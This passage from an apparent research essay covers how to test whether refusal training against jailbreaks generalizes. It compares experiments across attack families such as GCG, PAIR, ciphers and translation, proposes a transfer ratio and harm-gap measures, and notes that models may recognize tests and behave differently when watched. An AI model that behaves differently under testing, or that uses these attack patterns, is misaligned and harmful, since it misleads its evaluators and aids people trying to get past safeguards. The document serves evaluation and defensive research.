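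Testers often read a model's reasoning to see whether it has recognized a test, but this method may become less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) concludes from tests of unreleased models that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. A model can also recognize a test without writing that it has, so a reasoning trace that doesn't mention testing is weak evidence that the model didn't notice the test.

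Test recognition alone could make a model's robustness uneven. A well-known role-play template looks like a safety test, while a past-tense question could come from a curious person. A model that refuses more often when it detects a test would resist the template and answer the past-tense question, as Gemma 4 did, even if its refusal training had covered neither attack.

To measure this, a tester could put the same disguised requests into three settings: on their own, inside a long and realistic conversation, and after a statement that the prompt tests whether the model refuses harmful requests. Harmless versions of the requests in each setting would show whether the added text makes the model refuse more of everything. If harmful answers are much more common in the realistic conversation than in the other two settings, the standard test overstates how well the model refuses in ordinary use.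 The tester would need to repeat this for every attack family, because the results are probably most misleading for the families that look most like tests.

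## What the cases share, and which results would count as understanding

Most of the experiments so far compare how a model handles attacks it trained on with how it handles others. They differ in how different the two sets of attacks were and in what else the researchers checked. The table lists the main experiments. Each used its own judge and number of attempts, so results can be compared only within a row. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which tested small models, reports that success rates can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

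| Experiment | Trained on | Held out | How unlike | Controls | What transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | L-infinity distortions | Six other distortions | From close (L1) to remote (Fog) | Accuracy on clean images | Part of the robustness, and less of it after very hard training |
| R2D2 | GCG strings | Other strings, templates, rewordings | From close (PEZ) to remote (PAIR) | General ability; harmless lookalikes in a later study | Most of it to strings and templates, very little to PAIR and TAP |
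| AttentionSwitch | 15 plain harmful and 15 harmless requests | Strings, human jailbreaks, PAIR | Fairly unlike, but all readable | Ordinary harmless prompts and lookalikes | Nearly all |
| Past-tense repair of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Past-tense requests with refusals | Other past-tense requests | Same disguise | Harmless prompts, not reworded in the past tense | Nearly all within the past tense; no other family tested |
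| Refusals in 44 languages | Translated requests | 16 other languages | From close (Bosnian) to remote (Georgian) | Benign twins, but no direct comprehension check | Nearly all on average, little in Zulu |
| Reasoning from guidelines | Direct requests with reasoned refusals | Templates, SelfCipher, past tense, persuasion, PAIR | Fairly unlike, but all readable | A copy trained on plain refusals; lookalikes for one model | Nearly all to templates, much less to persuasion and PAIR |
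| Refusals of 47 jailbreaks | 47 prompts from one collection | 2,999 others from the same collection | Measured as a distance | General knowledge and 30 plain harmless prompts | Less with growing distance |
| Training without the refusal feature | Harmful requests, with the feature removed | GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, human jailbreaks | Fairly unlike, but all readable | Ordinary refusal training; lookalikes | Much, though PAIR still worked on about a fifth of requests |
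| GPT-5.1 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The same attacks on an older model | Unknown; success ranged from 0% to 94% over 30 attacks |

Transfer was usually partial and often varied a lot within a single experiment. Only the experiment with 44 languages tested benign twins in the held-out forms. In the other rows, we can't fully separate better recognition of harm from a greater tendency to refuse unusual prompts.

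### Where one family ends and another begins

The image and R2D2 experiments separate attacks by the algorithm that produces them, so GCG and PEZ count as different attacks although both add a string of odd characters. The tests on tense, codes and languages separate attacks by what the disguised request looks like. In *The Evaluation Game*, Wang and colleagues measured each prompt's distance from the training prompts instead of dividing attacks into families.

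How we define a held-out attack can change the verdict, as R2D2 shows. If we go by algorithm, R2D2 was tested on seven held-out attacks. With one answer per finished attack prompt, their average success rate was 60.3% against Zephyr, the comparison model, and 24.6% against R2D2. That 59% reduction looks like broad robustness. But if an attack counts as held out only when it changes the wording of the request, just PAP, PAIR and TAP remain. Their average was 52.7% against Zephyr and 44.4% against R2D2, a reduction of only 16%, which looks mostly like coverage.

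The result of the language experiment also depends on how a family is defined. Refusals carried over to 16 new families if each language counts as one, but the researchers held out no family if all translation counts as one. In *The Evaluation Game*, all the prompts came from one collection of jailbreaks. If we grouped them by surface form, we might put them in a single family and expect similar refusal rates throughout, but the rates fell with distance.

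Testers can reduce this problem by fixing the boundaries before they see any results, and by reporting separate success rates for new variants and for new families.

### A transfer ratio

A low success rate on a held-out family doesn't show how much the training helped, because the attack may have been weak from the start. A high rate can also mislead, because some attacks succeed fairly often even against models trained on them. UAR, the score that Kang and colleagues used for image classifiers, allows for hard attacks by dividing a classifier's accuracy by that of one trained on the attack. A similar ratio for refusals can allow for weak attacks as well:

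transfer ratio = (B − H) ÷ (B − I)

B is the attack success rate before training, H is the rate after training that left the family out, and I is the rate after training that included it. Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of requests before training, 50% when the family is left out and 5% when it is included, with one attempt per request. The ratio is (80 − 50) ÷ (80 − 5) = 0.40, so training without the family produced 40% of the improvement that training with it did. A ratio of 0 means training on other families didn't help, and a ratio of 1 means it helped as much as training on the family itself.

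To calculate the ratio, a tester has to train the model twice. Both runs should use the same number of examples, so that any difference between H and I comes from the family, not the amount of training.

Because we subtract from B, a model that gained nothing scores 0. UAR has no such baseline adjustment, and the undefended image classifier had an average held-out score of 14.0. To convert the image results roughly to the same scale, we can subtract 14.0 from each score and divide by 86, the difference between 14.0 and 100. This gives 0.33 for L-infinity training at strength 4, 0.27 at strength 16, and 0.43 for the best L2 training. The conversion treats the six held-out distortions as one.

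Few studies of language models report all three rates, but the results in *MixAT* let us calculate the ratio for two attacks on Zephyr. Persuasion succeeded on 87.5% of requests before training, on 47.5% after training on shifted embeddings alone, and on none once rewordings were included, so the ratio is 0.46. GCG succeeded on 85.0% before training, on 12.5% when it was left out of training, and on 2.5% when it was included, so the ratio is 0.88. The higher ratio for GCG makes sense because shifted embeddings resemble GCG more than they resemble persuasion. Both ratios are rough because they are based on only 40 requests.

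The ratio becomes unreliable when even training on the family barely lowers the attack success rate. If the three rates are 10%, 8% and 7%, the ratio is 0.67, but one more successful attack per 100 requests on the model trained without the family would cut it to 0.33.

### Harmful and benign requests, plain and disguised

A model that refused everything in an unfamiliar form would have a high transfer ratio, because the attacks would fail whether or not training had included their family. To detect this, a tester needs both harmful and benign requests, each in plain words and in disguise, which makes four cells. The table shows the refusal rates we would expect from three kinds of model that can all read the disguise.

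| What the model does | Plain harmful | Plain benign | Disguised harmful | Disguised benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes harm in both forms | High | Low | High | Low |
| Recognizes harm in plain requests and refuses the odd form | High | Low | High | High |
| Recognizes harm only in plain requests | High | Low | Low | Low |

Only the disguised benign requests distinguish a model that recognizes harm in both forms from one that refuses the odd form. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, measure the difference as

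harm gap = (refusal rate for harmful requests) − (refusal rate for benign requests)

The experiment covered four open models, with 100 requests in each cell. The benign requests had the same themes as the harmful ones. The disguise replaced letters with almost identical characters and placed the text in a template that labeled it as encoded.

| Model | Plain harmful refused | Plain benign refused | Disguised harmful refused | Disguised benign refused | Harm gap, plain → disguised |
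|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% | 82 → 0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% | 81 → 61 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% | 79 → 45 points |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% | 37 → 28 points |

Llama refused disguised benign requests as often as disguised harmful ones, so its refusals in this form no longer depended on harm. Qwen still distinguished the two fairly well. Poor comprehension doesn't explain the difference, because the models could decode 88% to 98% of the disguised text. A test that used only disguised harmful requests would miss this difference, because all four models look very safe on those requests and Llama looks safest.

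The disguise combined altered letters with a template, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the template around ordinary text. With the template alone, Llama's refusal rate on benign requests rose from 10% to 83%. Qwen's rose only from 11% to 12%, so its loss came from the altered letters. A complete test therefore needs two more cells for the template alone.

With a different encoding, bold mathematical letters, Qwen's harm gap was 77 points, almost as large as for plain requests, and Llama's was 18. Mistral refused everything, but it couldn't read the letters, so its result doesn't show whether it can recognize harmful requests.

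The benign cells can also show progress that a test with only harmful requests would miss. Tülu 3's developers released versions of the model from three successive stages of training. From the first to the last, refusal of disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, which could be chance. Refusal of disguised benign requests fell much more, from 79% to 48%, so the harm gap grew from 20 to 46 points. Training widened the gap for plain requests by about as much, from 55 to 80 points, so it remained about 35 points larger than the gap for disguised requests.

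These figures are refusal rates because the researchers didn't trust their judge of successful jailbreaks, which flagged 61% to 70% of the answers to plain benign prompts as successful jailbreaks. Their refusal judge also wrongly counted replies as refusals when they merely repeated the encoded text. The researchers excluded encodings where this error could substantially change the harm gap.

Researchers rarely test disguised benign requests. According to Zhang and colleagues, neither of two widely used over-refusal benchmarks mentions encodings. In 2023, Wei and colleagues included a harmless control with every attack, but it was a single prompt, and they used it to measure ability rather than refusal.

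WildJailbreak, the collection behind the 47 training prompts, contains plain and disguised prompts, both harmful and harmless, so it covers all four cells. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training on only the plain prompts and setting aside disguised prompts of both kinds for validation. That is close to a held-out design, but a tester would need fresh prompts if the validation results influenced the choice of model.

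Benign twins should also contain the words that attacks often use. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) gives an example in which adding one such word to a harmless prompt made a defended model reject it, while the model without the defense still answered.

The transfer ratio can use harm gaps instead of attack success rates. In the earlier example, attacks succeeded 80%, 50% and 5% of the time. If the model refused whenever an attack failed, it refused 20%, 50% and 95% of attacks. Suppose it also refused 5% of benign twins before training, 33% after training without the family, and 5% after training with it. The harm gaps are then 15, 17 and 90 points, and the ratio is (17 − 15) ÷ (90 − 15) = 0.03 instead of 0.40, because almost all the apparent transfer was over-refusal.

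### Changing the form and keeping the meaning

The four-cell test compares average rates, but a tester can also compare the same request in two forms. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, call a model's safety structurally general if a safe answer to one input guarantees a safe answer to every input with the same meaning. They link each request to its counterpart in another form and check, for every linked pair x and y, that

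the answer to x is safe if and only if the answer to y is safe

A model that answers every harmful request and a model that refuses everything both satisfy this rule, because neither treats the members of a pair differently. The rule measures only consistency, so a tester still needs attack success rates and benign twins.

Broomfield and colleagues wrote 4,136 harmful instructions in six forms each. The attacker sent an instruction in one message or split it over several, and asked for the answer in a cipher, Welsh or Tamil. An attack counted as successful if any run drew a harmful answer. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are out of date, but the comparison is still useful.

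Two attack formats can have similar average success rates but succeed on different requests. On average, attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time as single messages and 24.1% of the time when split. But of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split and 8.3% only as a single message.

Some of this disagreement is probably chance. If a request has a 50% chance of success in either form, one try in each form will give different results half the time. But chance should produce about as many disagreements in each direction, so the lopsided result for Claude 3 Opus suggests a real effect. Repeating each request in the same form would show how much disagreement to expect from chance alone.

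These tests also need to check whether the model understood the attack. Attacks that put Welsh or Tamil instructions into images succeeded less often than English ones, but the models properly understood only 2.83% of those images, compared with 44.82% of the instructions given as Welsh or Tamil text.

The researchers also built a defense on the same idea. It rewrites each prompt in plain English, gives the rewritten version to the model, and blocks the original if the model refuses it. With GPT-4o, this lowered the success rate of the two strongest image attacks from 44% to 6%, while refusals of benign prompts rose only from 13% to 17%. GPT-4o did the rewriting itself, so it must have been able to read many of the disguised requests, and the disguise had kept it from refusing them until they were in plain English.

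Any such test depends on the two forms having the same meaning. Broomfield and colleagues count a change of tense as preserving meaning, but a past-tense request can turn into a real question about history. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) say in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a good test on unfamiliar data needs a well-defined intended solution. A request in Welsh for working instructions meets this condition better than a question about how people once did something.

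### What each pattern of results supports

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on data like the training data but fails on data of a different kind. In their example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned their positions instead of their shapes.

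A model can learn similar shortcuts from refusal training, such as recognizing the wording of a familiar template. The next table lists four patterns that a held-out test might find, the conclusion each supports, and other possible causes of the pattern.

| Pattern | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Only trained families improve | Coverage | The model recognizes the harm in the other families but something else in the prompt outweighs the refusal |
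| Improvement fades with distance from the training prompts | Robustness that extends only part of the way | Distant prompts are harder |
| Held-out families improve, but the model also refuses their benign twins | A rule about unusual forms | The benign twins are ambiguous |
| Unlike families improve, the model answers their benign twins, and a check confirms that it can read them | Generalizing robustness, with recognition of harm in those forms | Earlier training already covered those families |

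When refusals improve only on the trained attack families, the developer has good reason to expect new families to succeed about as often as before. The model may still be able to recognize the harm in those attacks. GPT-4o refused many image attacks once they were put into plain English, so it lacked a link between the disguised form and its existing refusals.

If improvement fades with distance from the training prompts, the developer can trust the repair near those prompts but should test more widely before relying on it elsewhere. Training may still improve refusals on distant prompts, as it did for Mistral, which refused them far more often than before.

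If a model refuses both encoded attacks and their benign twins, its refusals are no evidence that it can recognize harm in encoded text. The lower attack success rate may still be useful. Someone running a service whose users never send encoded text might accept a model that rejects all of it.

The last pattern is the strongest evidence because each part counts against a simpler explanation. Using a family unlike the training attacks makes it less likely that the model is relying on memorized forms. The benign twins rule out a blanket refusal, and the comprehension check rules out a model that is safe only because it can't read the request.

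None of the experiments in the comparison table meets all these conditions. AttentionSwitch comes close, but its harmless prompts only looked harmful and didn't use the attacks' disguises. In Georgian, models became safer without refusing more benign twins, but their training had covered translation into many other languages. Qwen could read the bold mathematical letters and kept almost all of its harm gap, but outsiders don't know whether its safety training included similar text.

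Researchers who study psychological tests have names for these requirements. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about what it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two parts of this using tests of mathematical reasoning. Results from several such tests should agree to some degree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should separate mathematical reasoning from other abilities (discriminant validity).

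Testing refusals on several dissimilar attack families addresses convergent validity, because a model that recognizes harm should refuse harmful requests in every family it can read. Benign twins and comprehension checks address discriminant validity, because they separate recognition of harm from over-refusal and poor reading. A large set of harmful prompts that all use the same disguise doesn't address either kind of validity.

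### Why ten families are a small sample

A benchmark with ten attack families and 1,000 prompts in each has 10,000 prompts, but only ten observations about how a model handles new families. Adding prompts to each family gives a more precise estimate of that family's success rate, but doesn't show how well an eleventh family would work.

Suppose a model resists all ten, meaning that each succeeds on fewer than, say, 5% of requests with one attempt. Let p be the share of all families that would succeed more often than that. If the tester drew the ten at random, the chance that the model would resist all of them is (1 − p)^10. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is

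p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

So at 95% confidence, up to 26% of families could still succeed. The limit falls slowly as the sample grows:

| Families tested, all resisted | Share of families that could still succeed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

If one of the ten families succeeds, the limit rises from 26% to 39%.

Closely related attacks shouldn't count separately. If we count the six string attacks used to test AttentionSwitch as one family and leave out the plain requests, only three held-out families remain. Even if we count all three as resisted, the limit is 63%.

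The calculation also assumes that attack families are selected at random, which nobody has achieved. No complete list of families exists to draw from, and people keep inventing new ones. Testers mostly use published attacks, which are also the ones developers are most likely to have trained on. A model could resist every published family and fail on most unpublished ones, so the true share of families it fails on could be well above the calculated limit.

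This is a common weakness in tests of language models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their test items. Another 27.0% relied at least partly on readily available data. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

A tester could partly fix this by listing many families in advance and choosing at random which ones to hold out. The limit would then apply to that list, but not to attacks that nobody has thought of. Even a small share of families that still work matters for security, because attackers keep looking until they find one.

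### The dispute over "understanding"

If a model shows the strongest pattern for many dissimilar attack families, one view is that it understands which requests are harmful, because understanding means behaving stably and selectively across different forms of request. We judge people in much the same way. Geirhos and colleagues describe two history students, Alice, who tries to understand the subject, and Bob, who memorizes the textbook. Bob does better when the exam asks for facts, such as how many elephants Hannibal had. A teacher could find out which of them understands history by setting problems that the book doesn't answer, without examining their brains.

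On this view, a model that refuses a harmful request in an unfamiliar code and answers a matched harmless one has passed the same kind of test. Anyone who still denies that the model understands should say what further behavior would change their mind. If no behavior could, then a held-out test can't establish whether people understand either.

The opposing view is that broad enough coverage would produce the same behavior. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a lookup table would do just as well if we only wanted correct labels for a dataset. Similarly, a system could rewrite every prompt in plain English and compare it with a very long list of forbidden requests. It would refuse listed requests in any form it could translate, and it would answer their benign twins. The defense by Broomfield and colleagues shows that the rewriting step can work well. But the system would fail on a kind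 of harm missing from the list, even if the request were in plain English.

Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut adequately explains its behavior, though they don't deny that neural networks can acquire such abilities. They base this advice on a rule from the study of animals. In one case, rats seemed to tell colors apart in a maze but were actually smelling the paint.

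If the test attacks resemble the training data, coverage by that data is a good explanation for the model's refusals. It becomes less convincing if the model keeps passing tests with newly invented forms and new kinds of harm, because each pass requires us to assume more hidden coverage. When tested on another attack family unlike the training data, a model that understands harm should resist the attacks if it can read them, while a model that relies on coverage should usually fail.

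This makes part of the dispute testable, but only by someone who knows the training data. Evidence from inside models hasn't settled the dispute either. Probes trained on nine attacks often failed to predict whether a tenth would succeed, and Zhang and colleagues withdrew their attempt to use probes to explain the harm gap.

Part of the disagreement would remain even if both sides accepted every result. Some people would call extremely broad coverage a form of understanding, while others would require a particular kind of internal process. Bean and colleagues found that 47.8% of the definitions in the benchmarks they reviewed were contested, and they give harmlessness as an example. They advise researchers to say exactly what they mean. It is more informative to say that a model refuses harmful requests in 12 named forms, answers the benign twins and can read both than to say that it understands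 harm.

We can't infer a model's goals from either view. A model that meant to cause harm would also need the ability to recognize it. Two models could give identical results in all four cells and still act differently in situations the test didn't include, for example when one of them no longer detects a test. Failing a test doesn't show that a model has bad goals either, because the disguise may have misled it.
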